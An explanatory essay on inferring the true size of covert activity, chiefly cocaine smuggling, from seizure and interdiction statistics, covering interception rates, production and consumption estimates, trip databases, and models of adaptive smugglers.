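# Estimating the size of covert activity from interdiction and seizure statistics

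## What does a seizure count measure?

Police forces, customs services and inspectors see only the part of a covert activity that they catch. They publish figures for that part, and analysts have to infer the rest. Illegal drugs have some of the longest records, and the Home Office series for England and Wales goes back to 1973 (*Seizures of drugs in England and Wales, financial year ending 2025*, 2026). Analysts face the same problem in estimating how many AI chips are smuggled past export controls and how many data centers go unreported by their operators.

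The *flow* is the total quantity of the concealed activity in a period, caught or not. A *seizure* is the taking of goods by an authority, and statisticians count seizures either as events or as quantities. *Interdiction* means stopping a shipment or crossing on its way, whether or not anyone recovers the goods. The *interception rate* is the share of the flow that authorities stop or seize. Leaving aside cargo that smugglers throw overboard when a patrol boat appears, these quantities obey a simple relation:

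S = p × F

The quantity seized is the total flow multiplied by the interception rate. Suppose customs officers seize 10 tonnes of a drug in a year. If they catch 10 percent of what comes in, the flow was 100 tonnes. If they catch 50 percent, it was 20 tonnes. The seizure record is consistent with both estimates and with every estimate in between.

Smuggling is hardest to estimate when authorities rarely catch it, because a small error in p, the share of the flow that is seized, then changes the estimate more. If authorities seize 10 tonnes, lowering the guess at p from 50 to 45 percent raises the estimated flow from 20 tonnes to about 22. Lowering it by the same five points, from 10 to 5 percent, raises the estimate from 100 tonnes to 200.

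More years of data do not help by themselves, because each year adds one seizure total and two unknowns, the seizure rate and the flow. Statisticians call this a problem of *identification*, meaning that the data, with the stated assumptions, cannot determine a unique value for the unknown quantity. Seizures do set a minimum for the flow, since nobody can seize more than exists. The Congressional Research Service, in *Illicit Drug Flows and Seizures in the United States* (2019), calls the seized share of drugs arriving at the US border "unknowable". That is right if seizure records are the only data, but too strong as a general claim, because agencies can also compare seizures with separate estimates of production or consumption.

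### Interception and detection

Authorities also learn about shipments they never stopped. An arrested smuggler or a ledger may give investigators evidence of several years of past deliveries at once. The *detection rate* is the share of the flow that observers learn about, including shipments discovered only after delivery. It can be much higher than the interception rate.

If officers seize 10 tonnes of a 100-tonne flow and a later investigation documents another 15 tonnes that reached buyers, the interception rate is 10 percent and the detection rate is 25 percent. An analyst can estimate the total by applying a *multiplier*, which is one divided by the detection rate, to the detected quantity. Here the multiplier is 4, and 4 × 25 gives the correct 100 tonnes. An analyst who instead divides the 25 detected tonnes by the interception rate gets 250 tonnes, and one who applies the multiplier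 to the seizures alone gets 40. These mistakes are easy to make because newspapers and court papers mix seized shipments with those discovered later. Investigations also take years, so the detected total for a recent year will usually keep growing after its seizure total has settled.

The US government's Consolidated Counterdrug Database records detections, seizures and disruptions of drug shipments, according to the Congressional Research Service, and officials vet it every quarter to remove duplicates. British customs once used a measure called "drugs prevented", which was harder to interpret. According to Dorn's *Performance Management, Indicators and Drug Enforcement*, it added the amount seized in an operation to the amount an officer thought the same organisation would have trafficked over the following year. The second amount is a forecast about shipments that never took place, so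 the total corresponds to neither an interception rate nor a detection rate.

### What else moves the number

The most obvious influence on a seizure count is *enforcement effort*, meaning the searches, patrols, inspections and investigations that produce detections. More searches of the same traffic will normally yield more seizures. But recorded seizures can also jump when the amount of searching barely changes. According to the Home Office, police forces in England and Wales recorded 14 percent more drug seizures in the year to March 2025 than in the year before, while stop and searches for drugs rose by 0.5 percent. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 42 percent more seizures. In February 2024 it had moved to a new recording system that captures more types of seizure, including drugs officers find in public places and substances the public hands in. The Home Office says only that the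 new system may have contributed, but the 42 percent rise can't be read as growth in London's drug trade.

Officers also target their searches where they expect to find something, so seized loads are not a random sample of all loads. Suppose 50 tonnes arrive in shipping containers, where officers catch 16 percent, and 50 tonnes by speedboat, where they catch 4 percent. They seize 8 tonnes from containers and 2 from boats. Someone looking only at seizures would conclude that containers carry 80 percent of the trade, when they carry half. The overall interception rate of 10 percent is an average weighted by how much travels on each route, and it differs from the rate on either one.

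From 2012 to 2018, US Customs and Border Protection made 86 percent of its cocaine seizures, by weight, at official ports of entry. Most cocaine may well come through the ports, and the Congressional Research Service notes that intelligence also suggests this. But inspectors at ports can examine every arriving vehicle if they choose, so the share could also be high because cocaine is easier to find there. Seizure figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

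Smugglers also influence the sample. Dorn describes organisers who let the authorities take certain shipments as a business expense, and who use informants to misdirect investigators with false information. Such a seizure is counted like any other, though it may have left the organisation safer.

Reporting rules determine which seizures are included in a national total. The United States has no central database of drug seizures by all its law enforcement agencies. The nearest equivalent is the National Seizure System. According to the Congressional Research Service, five federal agencies must report seizures above certain sizes to it, while all other agencies report voluntarily. Small seizures and those made by many local police forces can therefore be missing. Totals can also be too high if two agencies work on a case and both report the seizure. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Statistical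 Bulletin 2026* (2026) warns of this double counting but says that countries usually avoid it. In England and Wales, a seizure from a joint operation counts for whichever agency takes possession of the drugs. The Home Office's user guide to *Seizures of drugs in England and Wales* (2026) also explains that a seizure of cocaine and cannabis together counts once in the overall total but once under each drug, so adding up the figures for each drug overstates the number of seizures.

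Purity matters when analysts compare seizures with production or consumption. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, cited by the Congressional Research Service, has reported that fentanyl shipped directly from China is often more than 90 percent pure, while fentanyl crossing from Mexico averages less than 10 percent. A kilogram from China can therefore contain more than nine times as much fentanyl as a kilogram from Mexico, but both are recorded as one kilogram. Correcting for this requires laboratory data, which are not always available. The Home Office has had no purity figures to accompany its seizure statistics since the government closed the Forensic Science Service, which supplied them up to the year ending March 2011.

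### Number and weight

The number of seizures and the weight seized can show opposite trends. In the year to March 2025, the number of powder cocaine seizures in England and Wales rose by 14 percent, to 24,492, while the weight seized fell by 35 percent, from 28.27 tonnes to 18.46 tonnes.

The explanation is that seizures vary greatly in size. The Home Office reports that 63 percent of them involved less than a gram. Border Force, which polices ports and airports, made about 3 percent of the seizures but took 86 percent of the weight. Its average seizure works out at roughly 20 kilograms, compared with about 106 grams for the police. Border Force made more cocaine seizures than the year before (786 against 648, by subtraction from the published totals), but their average weight halved. It found fewer loads of 100 kilograms or more, which the Home Office considers the likely cause of the fall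 in total weight.

A single large seizure can noticeably change the EU's annual total. The EU Drugs Agency's *Cocaine* (2025) describes Spain's largest ever cocaine seizure, 13 tonnes hidden among bananas from Ecuador in 2024. EU countries made 97,000 cocaine seizures that year, totalling 330 tonnes, according to the agency's *Cocaine* (2026), so this one supplied about 4 percent of the weight. If inspectors had missed it, the EU total would have been noticeably lower even though traffickers had shipped the same amount, and 13 more tonnes would have reached the streets.

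The European agency, then called the EMCDDA, preferred the number of seizures to their weight for following trends because a few large seizures can distort the weight. The methods page of its *Statistical Bulletin 2021* (2021) gives this reason and adds that changes in law or police practice affect all the trend data. Using the number of seizures reduces noise, but the same page notes that small retail seizures make up a major part of the count. A count dominated by small seizures is steadier than the weight because it measures something closer to street policing than to imports.

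Whichever measure an analyst picks, S, p and F have to be in the same unit. If officers stop one of ten shipments, nine weighing 10 kilograms each and one weighing 910, they have intercepted 10 percent of the shipments but either 1 percent or 91 percent of the weight, depending on which one they stopped. A per-shipment interception rate is no use for estimating total tonnage from tonnage seized unless large and small shipments are equally likely to be intercepted, and there is seldom reason to think they are.

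### Success or volume?

People have long interpreted a rise in seizures either as a sign that the authorities are doing better (the *enforcement reading*) or as a sign that more is coming in (the *volume reading*). Britain's Committee of Public Accounts raised both possibilities with the customs service in a 1999 report that Dorn quotes, and complained that the department's indicators did not distinguish between them. Its members asked how many smuggling organisations there were, so that they could judge the number dismantled. The head of customs replied that nobody in the country could give a fully satisfactory answer.

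Both readings are still in use. A Home Office news story on the latest figures quotes a minister, Mike Tapp, presenting record seizures as a success that cost gangs almost £3 billion in a year. The UN Regional Information Centre's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026) reports a sevenfold rise in cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe between 2014 and 2023 alongside sharply rising consumption. The Home Office's own statisticians warn against taking a large seized quantity as a sign of how available drugs are or how many people use them.

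In terms of S = p × F, the enforcement reading assumes that F stayed the same, so any change in S comes from p. The volume reading assumes that p stayed the same. Reuter and Grittner, in the encyclopedia entry *Seizures of Drugs*, call both assumptions extreme. If the flow had stayed constant, the sevenfold rise in seizures would require a sevenfold rise in the interception rate, which is impossible if the rate started above about 14 percent. Had it started at 10 percent, authorities would have been catching 70 percent of Europe's cocaine by 2023, which is hard to reconcile with rising consumption. The pure enforcement reading therefore looks untenable here. That does not establish the pure volume reading, which requires the flow to have grown sevenfold, because a flow three and a half times as large and an interception rate twice as high would produce the same record.

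Reuter and Grittner add that seizures depend not only on the quantity shipped and the skill of the authorities but also on the care smugglers take, which both readings leave out. That care probably depends on what a lost load costs to replace. When a good harvest makes cocaine cheap at the source, smugglers spend less on hiding it, and the share seized is likely to rise. Suppose the flow grows from 100 to 150 tonnes and cheaper supply raises the interception rate from 10 to 15 percent. Seizures then rise from 10 tonnes to 22.5. Anyone who took this as a measure of volume would conclude that the trade had grown by 125 percent when it had grown by 50, and anyone who took it as a measure of enforcement would credit officers who had done nothing differently. Reuter and Grittner think something like this happened in the United States in the 1980s, when rapid growth in shipments and a falling replacement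 cost together pushed cocaine seizures up.

### Weighing the readings with Bayes' rule

Choosing between such explanations takes evidence that is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of a second, before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

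If seizures double, an analyst might think it equally likely that the flow doubled or that the interception rate did, which gives odds of 1 to 1. Both explanations predict the doubling equally well, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The analyst then learns that the street price has fallen. If a fall has a 60 percent chance when the flow has doubled and a 20 percent chance when enforcement has improved, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the odds of a larger flow become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. A colleague who began at odds of 1 to 4 for a larger flow, or 20 percent, would move to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. The fall in price triples the odds for both of them, so their odds still differ by a factor of four.

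The 60 and 20 percent are made up for the example, and in a real case people would argue about them. The EU Drugs Agency reports that retail cocaine in Europe has become cheaper and purer over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that enforcement has been restricting supply. The strength of that evidence depends on how often prices fall for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper production in South America.

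## How do agencies turn seizures into estimates of total volume?

Seizures equal the flow multiplied by the interception rate, so to estimate the flow, an agency has to either assume a rate, which is the simplest method, or measure the flow another way. It can estimate how much of a drug the world produces, estimate how much users consume, or compile intelligence on individual smuggling trips. Analysts have tried all four methods on cocaine, and their estimates differ so much that one year's seizures at US ports could be 2 percent of the flow or 18 percent.

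### A fixed multiplier

The customary assumption is "we catch 10 percent", which means a multiplier of ten. The only input is the amount seized.

The weak point is the assumption that the interception rate is the same everywhere and in every year. Assuming a constant rate over time means treating every rise in seizures as a rise in smuggling. Rates also differ a lot between places. A 2009 UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report on Afghan opium, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction*, estimated that authorities intercepted a fifth of the world's opiates each year, but only 4 to 5 percent on the route through Central Asia to Russia. To estimate total volume on that route, seizures would have to be multiplied by 20 to 25.

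For the world's cocaine, 10 percent is clearly too low an estimate of the share seized. Authorities seized 2,275 tonnes in 2023, according to NDTV's coverage of the UN's *World Drug Report 2025*. If that were 10 percent of the total, the total would be 22,750 tonnes, about six times UNODC's estimate of world production that year.

The figure could still be right for a single border. Suppose police in the producing country, navies at sea and customs officers at the destination each catch 10 percent of what reaches them. Then about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) gets past all three, so together they catch about 27 percent. An interception rate therefore means little unless we know which part of the route it covers.

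### Production compared with seizures

For drugs made from plants, analysts can start from the crop. As the Congressional Research Service explains, they use satellite images to measure the area under coca and take account of the fields that governments report having destroyed. They combine this area with estimates of the yield per hectare from crop studies and of the cocaine that laboratories extract from the leaf from processing tests. The result is "potential pure" production, the amount of pure cocaine the harvest would yield if all of it were processed. Dividing the pure weight of all seizures by this figure gives a worldwide interception rate.

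Suppose the images show 200,000 hectares of coca, a hectare yields 5 tonnes of leaf a year, and a tonne of leaf yields 1.6 kilograms of cocaine. Potential production is then 1,600 tonnes. If each of the three inputs is 10 percent below its true value, the true total is about 2,200 tonnes.

The cultivated area is probably the most reliable input, although clouds can hide fields, and growers mix coca with legal crops or move to smaller plots. The weakest assumption is that the yields and processing rates found in tests hold for the whole crop. Harvests vary with weather, soil and plant disease, and laboratories vary in their chemicals and their workers' skill.

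Analysts also have to correct seizures for purity. If authorities seize 400 tonnes of cocaine that is 70 percent pure, the haul contains 280 tonnes of pure cocaine. If the world produces 1,000 tonnes of pure cocaine, the interception rate is 28 percent, rather than the 40 percent implied by the uncorrected weight.

UNODC's *World Drug Report 2012* compared the 694 tonnes of cocaine seized worldwide in 2010 with production of 788 to 1,060 tonnes of pure cocaine. Dividing seizures by production without adjusting for purity gives an interception rate of 65 to 88 percent. UNODC warned that the comparison could mislead because the average purity of the seized cocaine is unknown and because some seizures, especially large ones at sea, may be counted twice.

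An implausible interception rate can also reveal a bad production estimate. The UN drug office's figures in *Global Illicit Drug Trends 2000*, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Interdiction Estimate Accuracy*, implied that authorities had intercepted 46 percent of the world's cocaine and 17 percent of its opiates in 1998. The cocaine rate would rise to 50 percent in 1999 if seizures stayed about the same. The office thought the cocaine rate looked extremely high and doubted the production estimates behind it, which stood at 765 tonnes for 1999. A 50 percent rate implies seizures of about 380 tonnes. If those seizures were a third of the cocaine produced, production would have been nearly 1,150 tonnes.

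The cocaine rate could be correct even though the opiate rate was lower. Farrel (1995), in *Global Rate of Interception of Illicit Opiates and Cocaine 1980-94*, used the same method and estimated that authorities intercepted perhaps a third or more of cocaine in the early 1990s, but less than a fifth of opiates. He attributed the difference to US enforcement, which would mean that cocaine smugglers lost a larger share of their goods. However, he took his production figures mainly from the US State Department, and if they were also too low, his cocaine rate was too high.

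UNODC later became more accepting of high rates. The 2017 figures in its *World Drug Report 2019* imply a rate of 64.5 percent before any purity correction. According to McSweeney, in *Reliable drug war data*, UNODC interpreted this as a sign of effective law enforcement.

The latest figures are for 2024. Palacios (2026), in *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds*, reports that UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* puts potential cocaine production at about 4,100 pure tonnes, with a plausible range of 3,800 to 4,700. Colombia seized about 966 tonnes, roughly 40 percent of the world total, so about 2,400 tonnes were seized worldwide. Without a purity correction, seizures equal 59 percent of potential production. If the seized cocaine averaged 70 percent purity, the share is 41 percent, or 36 to 44 percent across UNODC's production range. At 50 percent purity, it is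 29 percent.

Changes in the inputs also make it harder to compare years. UNODC's estimate for 2023 was 3,708 tonnes, 34 percent more than for 2022. NDTV reports that UNODC attributed the increase mainly to a larger area of coca in Colombia and to updated yield data. New yield data can raise the estimate in a single year even if the fields became more productive over several years, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole 34 percent as one year's growth.

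UNODC notes that production and seizures have risen together, and its *Cocaine manufacture and seizures* gives a correlation of 0.95 between them for 2005 to 2024, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. We can infer very little about the interception rate from this correlation, because if true production had been twice the estimate in every year, the correlation would be the same and the rate would be half as high.

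Even the direction of change in the interception rate is uncertain. Cocaine production rose by 75 percent and seizures by 125 percent between 2010 and 2020, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2022*. UNODC thought the interception rate had probably risen but said it could not give a precise figure because purity was unknown. Taken at face value, the two increases imply that the rate was 29 percent higher in 2020 than in 2010. It would not have risen at all if the average purity of seized cocaine had fallen from 70 to 54 percent.

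### Working back from consumption

An agency can also estimate total volume from consumption. If none of the drug is re-exported and dealers' stocks stay level, the amount that arrives equals what users consume plus what authorities seize. Suppose users consume 120 tonnes of a drug a year, measured at full purity, and officers seize another 30 at the border or inside the country. Then 150 tonnes arrive each year, and the interception rate is 20 percent.

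Analysts can estimate consumption from surveys by multiplying the number of users by the average amount each takes. If 2 million users take 60 pure grams each a year, they consume 120 tonnes. The weakest assumption is that the survey reaches the heaviest users and that they answer honestly. Household surveys miss people who are homeless or in prison. If a survey misses 200,000 people who take 300 grams each a year, the estimate omits 60 tonnes, which is half the amount it includes.

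Analysts can instead divide users' total spending by the price of a pure gram of cocaine. If users spend $18 billion a year and a pure gram costs $150, they buy 120 tonnes. But users rarely know how pure their cocaine is, so analysts have to work out that price from laboratory tests of street samples. Spending figures also leave out the cocaine that some users get free or in return for helping a dealer.

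Wastewater analysis estimates cocaine consumption without surveying users. The body turns part of each dose into benzoylecgonine, which leaves in urine, and chemists measure its concentration where sewage enters a treatment plant. At 1 microgram per litre, a plant that receives 200 million litres of sewage a day takes in 200 grams of benzoylecgonine daily. If 35 percent of each dose leaves the body in this form, analysts divide by 0.35, multiply by 1.05 because a cocaine molecule is slightly heavier, and get 600 grams of pure cocaine a day. If the true share is 30 percent, the answer is 700 grams. The sample includes heavy users and needs no purity correction. The larger risk is in extending the result from the sampled cities and days to a whole country and year.

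Agencies can also check production estimates against consumption. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* subtracts seizures from production and finds that the cocaine left for users could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. The number of users grew much more slowly, from 17 million to 25 million in the decade to 2023, according to NDTV. If both are right, either the average user takes nearly three times as much as before or a lot of cocaine is going into stocks or to users whom surveys miss. UNODC suggests that traffickers are looking for new markets. The production estimates may also have risen faster than production itself.

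### Counting smuggling trips

From 1978, McSweeney writes, US officials combined seizure data with estimates of production and US consumption to calculate how much cocaine crossed the "transit zone", the seas and countries between South America and the US border. Errors in each input carried over into the result, and the resulting ranges were too wide for Congress to judge whether interdiction was working. In the early 1990s, officials began to list individual smuggling trips in what became the Consolidated Counterdrug Database.

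The entries come from informants, wiretaps, radar, satellites and other sources. The interdiction work behind them involves 26 US agencies and 20 foreign partners. Each entry lists the date, route, type of vessel or aircraft, amount of cocaine and outcome. Officials classify the cocaine as "delivered", "seized" or "lost". They count it as lost if smugglers throw it overboard, destroy it or turn back.

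From the 2013 to the 2018 financial year, agencies logged an average of 5,509 alerts a year about suspected drug movements. Officials excluded 46 percent of them from the database because there was too little corroborating evidence of cocaine on board. That left 17,777 trips over the six years. In an average year, authorities seized the cocaine or disrupted the trip in 7.5 percent of cases.

A trip can therefore enter the database even if nobody stops it, which makes the database much more informative than a seizure record. General John Kelly, then head of US Southern Command, told a Senate committee in 2014 that he watched 74 percent of suspected maritime trafficking go by because he lacked the ships and aircraft to pursue it.

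Unless someone seizes the cocaine, analysts estimate a trip's load from the carrying capacity of that type of boat or aircraft. A boat that could carry 2 tonnes but left half empty may go into the database at 2 tonnes. Since authorities stop fewer than one listed trip in ten, most of the database's tonnage depends on the assumption that smugglers fill their boats and aircraft.

The database also misses trips. It doesn't routinely cover cocaine in container ships and other commercial vessels, and it covers onward movements by land less thoroughly. It is most complete where agencies concentrate their informants and patrols, which its staff call the "spotlight effect". If smugglers move to a quieter stretch of coast, the recorded flow can fall until the agencies shift their efforts there. The recorded number of trips is therefore a minimum, but the tonnage could be too high or too low.

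The estimated transit volumes are hard to reconcile with estimates of production. In McSweeney's figures, the flow rises from 652 tonnes in 2011 to 1,254 tonnes in 2015. In 2017 the Coast Guard seized 224 tonnes, which was 8.2 percent of the flow it was trying to stop, so that flow was about 2,700 tonnes. UNODC estimated that the world produced 1,976 tonnes of pure cocaine that year. Even at 70 percent purity, 2,700 tonnes would contain about 1,900 tonnes of pure cocaine, leaving almost nothing for the container trade or for smuggling outside the transit zone. Unless smugglers drew on stocks from earlier years, either UNODC's production estimate was too low or the database overstated the size of the loads.

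There is a similar gap further along the route. In 2015, authorities removed 335 of the 1,254 tonnes in transit, leaving 919 tonnes, but the best estimate of US consumption that year was 108 tonnes. McSweeney suggests that traffickers may have stockpiled cocaine or sent more of it to other markets, or that Americans used more than estimated. Other analysts have blamed inconsistencies in the database. McSweeney considers the database conservative because officials reject so many alerts. That is a good argument about the number of trips, but it does little to support the estimates of how much each boat carried.

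The database's and the UN's seizure figures also differ. For 2012 to 2014, the US figures show 525 tonnes of cocaine removed from the transit zone, while 18 countries and territories there reported seizures of 271 tonnes to the UN. The US total includes cocaine that smugglers lost as well as what authorities seized, and it covers the high seas. The UN relies on reports from governments, some of which didn't report every year.

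McSweeney takes the difference as a sign of systemic problems in the UN data. But the United States isn't among the 18, and the UN's *World Drug Report 2020* lists 254 tonnes of US cocaine seizures in 2018, most of them made outside the US mainland. Some of the cocaine seemingly missing from the UN's regional figure may therefore be counted under the United States.

Agencies had a reason to prefer the older estimates. When the Coast Guard adopted the database in 2009, it noted that the new flow figures had historically been more than 60 percent higher than the old ones and could make its performance appear to drop. An agency that had claimed to stop 10 percent of the flow would report stopping only 6.25 percent if the flow estimate rose by 60 percent and its seizures stayed the same. McSweeney thinks this may be why many agencies kept using the older method for years.

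### The US seizure effectiveness rate

US law also requires an official interception rate for cocaine. The U.S. Code defines a "cocaine seizure effectiveness rate" as the amount seized by officers at ports of entry, divided by the estimated flow through ports on the land border with Mexico and Canada. The Department of Homeland Security's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025) gives these figures, in tonnes and for years ending in September:

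| Year | Seized at all ports | Seized at land ports | Estimated flow | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 24.0 | 9.1 | 1,274 | 1.9% |
| 2017 | 28.3 | 10.8 | 1,136 | 2.5% |
| 2018 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 1,187 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 40.5 | 9.0 | 849 | 4.8% |
| 2020 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 905 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 35.0 | 10.7 | 1,174 | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 26.2 | 10.6 | 1,187 | 2.2% |

The denominator comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its analysts estimate how much cocaine leaves South America for the United States, then subtract what authorities remove on the way, what people consume in the transit zone and what goes on to other countries. The estimate also draws on figures for production and US consumption, so it shares weaknesses with several of the methods above. The department later revised the 2019 flow estimate because some smuggling events had entered the agency's database late.

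Despite its name, the published rate covers more than the land border. The US government has no estimate of how much cocaine passes through the land ports, so the department divides seizures at all ports, including airports and seaports, by the total flow. This made a large difference in 2020, when the rate fell from 4.8 to 2.1 percent. Seizures fell by 21.2 tonnes that year, but only 2 tonnes of the drop occurred at land ports. One or two very large shipments could account for the other 19 tonnes, since Spain found 13 tonnes in a single load of bananas in 2024.

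Officers at the land ports seized roughly 0.9 percent of the cocaine that came through them if all the cocaine in the 2022 estimate took that route, and 1.8 percent if half did. The US Drug Enforcement Administration thinks most of the cocaine enters across the southwest border, though some of that crosses between the ports.

Other border statistics, like the cocaine rate, depart from their legal definitions. Heather MacLeod, a director at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, writes in HSToday's *DHS Border Metrics Continue to Show Gaps in Accuracy and Statutory Alignment* that 19 of the 40 measures in the department's report differ from their definitions in scope or calculation.

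The choice of denominator affects the interception rate far more than these differences in scope do. In 2016, officers seized 24 tonnes of cocaine at all ports, 1.9 percent of the Defense Intelligence Agency's flow estimate of 1,274 tonnes. If an analyst instead estimates the flow by adding the 24 tonnes to the 108 tonnes that Americans consumed in 2015, ignoring seizures inside the country, the flow is 132 tonnes and the interception rate is 18 percent. Both estimates can be right only if well over 1,000 tonnes entered the United States in a year without Americans using it.

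## When seizures fall, has activity fallen or has evasion improved?

Suppose smugglers ship 100 tonnes of a drug in one year and officers seize 10. The next year, officers seize 5. Several changes could produce this drop in seizures. The flow may have halved to 50 tonnes while the interception rate stayed at 10 percent, or the flow may have stayed at 100 tonnes while the rate fell to 5 percent. Smuggling may even have grown to 120 tonnes while the rate fell to about 4.2 percent.

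Taking logarithms of S = p × F turns the product into a sum:

change in ln S = change in ln F + change in ln p

When seizures halve, ln S falls by 0.693. In the third history, ln F rises by 0.182 and ln p falls by 0.875, which add to −0.693. Percentages don't add this way when changes are large. A 20 percent rise in the flow and a 58 percent fall in the rate sum to −38 percent, although seizures fell by 50 percent.

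An analyst who has an independent estimate of the flow can calculate how the interception rate changed. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Defense Department, reports that US marijuana seizures fell from 4,000 tonnes in 1981 to 2,000 in 1985, while official estimates of imports hardly changed. If those estimates were right, the interception rate halved. *Sealing the Borders* suggests this happened because patrols at sea had made Colombian marijuana risky to ship, and smugglers seem to have switched to marijuana from Mexico and from within the United States.

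Cocaine seizures, by contrast, rose over the same years from less than 2 tonnes to more than 25. Estimated imports rose by 150 percent, so the interception rate must have risen at least fivefold. The import price of cocaine nevertheless fell sharply. These calculations depend on the import estimates, which were rough.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Seizures may fall because the flow has shrunk. Producers may have less to sell, or users may want less. *Deterrence* also reduces the flow, as some smugglers decide that the pay no longer justifies the risk of prison or a lost cargo, and stop. Seizures may also fall because the interception rate has dropped. This can happen through *displacement*, in which smugglers respond to enforcement by moving to another route, place or method. They may also stay on the same route and hide the goods better, or officers may search less. A change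 in how an agency records seizures can also lower the reported figure, even if neither the flow nor the true interception rate has changed.

The table lists how other evidence would normally change under each explanation, all else being equal. The price is per pure gram because dealers who run short often dilute the drug and keep the price of a bag the same.

| Explanation | Price | Purity | Use and deaths | Seizures elsewhere | Seizures per search |
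|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less supply | Up | Down | Down | Down | Down |
| Less demand | Down | Same or up | Down | Down | Down |
| Deterrence | Up | Same or down | Down | Down | Down |
| Displacement | Same or slightly up | Same | Same | Up | Down |
| Better concealment | Same or slightly up | Same | Same | Same | Down |
| Less enforcement effort | Same or slightly down | Same | Same | Same | Same or up |
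| Changed reporting | Same | Same | Same | Same | Down on paper |

Seizures per search can rise when enforcement is cut, because officers will probably drop their least promising searches first. Deaths are a weaker guide than drug use to whether activity has fallen, because better emergency treatment can reduce deaths even when people take as much of the drug as before.

Deterrence and a supply failure look almost the same to a drug user, but they have opposite effects on the price in the producing country. A bad harvest raises that price, whereas deterring smugglers lowers it because unsold stock accumulates there. Deterrence therefore widens the gap between the export price and the import price. Reuter and colleagues use this gap as their main measure of whether interdiction works.

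### Replacing what officers seize

Smugglers can also ship more to make up for their losses. Suppose buyers want 90 tonnes a year and keep getting it. With an interception rate of 10 percent, smugglers have to ship 100 tonnes. If the rate rises to 20 percent, they have to ship 112.5 tonnes, because 80 percent of 112.5 is 90. In general, if D is the amount delivered:

F = D / (1 − p)

Seizures rise from 10 tonnes to 22.5. Officers can truthfully report that they have doubled their interception rate, but users receive the same amount as before.

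If the interception rate drops from 10 to 5 percent, smugglers can deliver 90 tonnes by shipping about 94.7 tonnes instead of 100, and seizures fall from 10 tonnes to about 4.7. The flow has fallen by about 5 percent without anyone using less of the drug. An analyst studying harm to users should therefore estimate deliveries as well as the flow.

For cocaine, the extreme assumption of full replacement may be close to the truth. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug-policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in an article from the Inter-American Dialogue (2026), a Washington think tank, that traffickers who lose a big shipment "can usually just replace it". This is because drugs are cheap to produce and expensive to distribute. *Quantity Illusions and Paradoxes of Drug Interdiction* (Reuter, 1988) therefore proposes measuring seizures by their replacement cost. A kilogram seized at the border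 costs traffickers less to replace than one seized near the final buyer, so counting kilograms overstates what border agencies achieve.

Interdiction still raises smugglers' costs. They have to ship more for each kilogram delivered, pay lawyers, and replace boats and aircraft. Reuter thinks the largest cost is the extra pay crews demand when arrest becomes more likely. If smugglers pass these costs on, the price of the drug rises and people buy less. Enforcement can therefore reduce use even when smugglers replace seized shipments, but only to the extent that it raises the price.

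### Two models of smugglers who adapt

In the 1980s, Congress considered making the Defense Department the lead agency for drug interdiction. *Sealing the Borders* used a computer model called SOAR (Simulation of Adaptive Response) to examine what increased military help would achieve. Earlier analyses had assumed that smugglers would not change their behavior when, for example, radar coverage of southern Florida improved.

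In SOAR, smugglers choose among eleven routes. They learn how risky each one is from the share of shipments that officers stop there, and shift traffic to bring in a fixed quantity at the lowest total cost. That cost includes lost drugs, lost vehicles, training for new crews and pay for the risk of prison. This pay rises faster than the risk. The agencies move first and the smugglers respond after a delay.

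In the simulation, officers initially intercepted 20 percent of cocaine shipments. Raising the rate to 50 percent on five of the eleven routes increased seizures by 58 percent and total smuggling costs by 38 percent, but the cost of getting cocaine to the final user rose by only about 4 percent. Even with ten routes at 50 percent, the final cost rose by less than 10 percent, because one route was still relatively safe and smuggling accounted for only about a tenth of the retail price.

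In a second set of runs, consumption could respond to the import price, and it fell by 15 percent with five hardened routes and by 25 percent with ten. These falls look large for retail price rises of about 4 and 10 percent. They would require users to be very sensitive to price, or dealers to raise prices by much more than their own costs rose. I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

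Marijuana smugglers were more vulnerable. With ten hardened routes, marijuana consumption fell by 60 percent, although the model left out domestic growers, who could have replaced part of the lost supply. Reuter and colleagues also describe a separate model in which smugglers become harder to catch as they gain experience, so the interception rate can fall year after year even if officers work just as hard.

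SOAR treats routes as a list, but Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) put them on a map of Central America in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*. Their model, NarcoLogic, is agent-based, meaning that it simulates individual decision-makers whose choices produce the overall pattern. Two competing trafficking organisations choose which local transporters to use, the transporters decide where to send the cocaine next, and a single interdiction force decides which routes to patrol.

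The model runs in monthly steps up to 2014. If a shipment travels along a patrolled route, the interdiction force seizes all of it, and the transporters at both ends revise their view of the risk. An organisation opens new transfer points elsewhere when its losses exceed what it will tolerate, and concentrates on fewer points when losses are small, to keep more of the profit. The force returns to routes where it has made large seizures until those routes are no longer productive.

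The researchers compared the model's results with the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, the US record of known smuggling trips. The model reproduced the southward spread of trafficking through Central America and, in several places, the rough timing and size of the recorded flows. It did badly in Guatemala's Petén region. A version without the two organisations, in which local transporters made all the decisions, did much worse overall.

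They then varied how many routes the force could patrol. More patrols increased the volume seized and made the typical delivery smaller. But above the lowest level of patrolling, the value of the typical seizure did not change significantly, and the number of active transfer points did not fall. Cocaine is worth $4,500 a kilogram in Panama and gains about $4.46 a kilogram with every further kilometre north. The simulated organisations accept large losses early in the journey more readily than small, valuable ones near its end. A force that measures success by tonnes seized could therefore report a great improvement even if smugglers were losing no more money than before.

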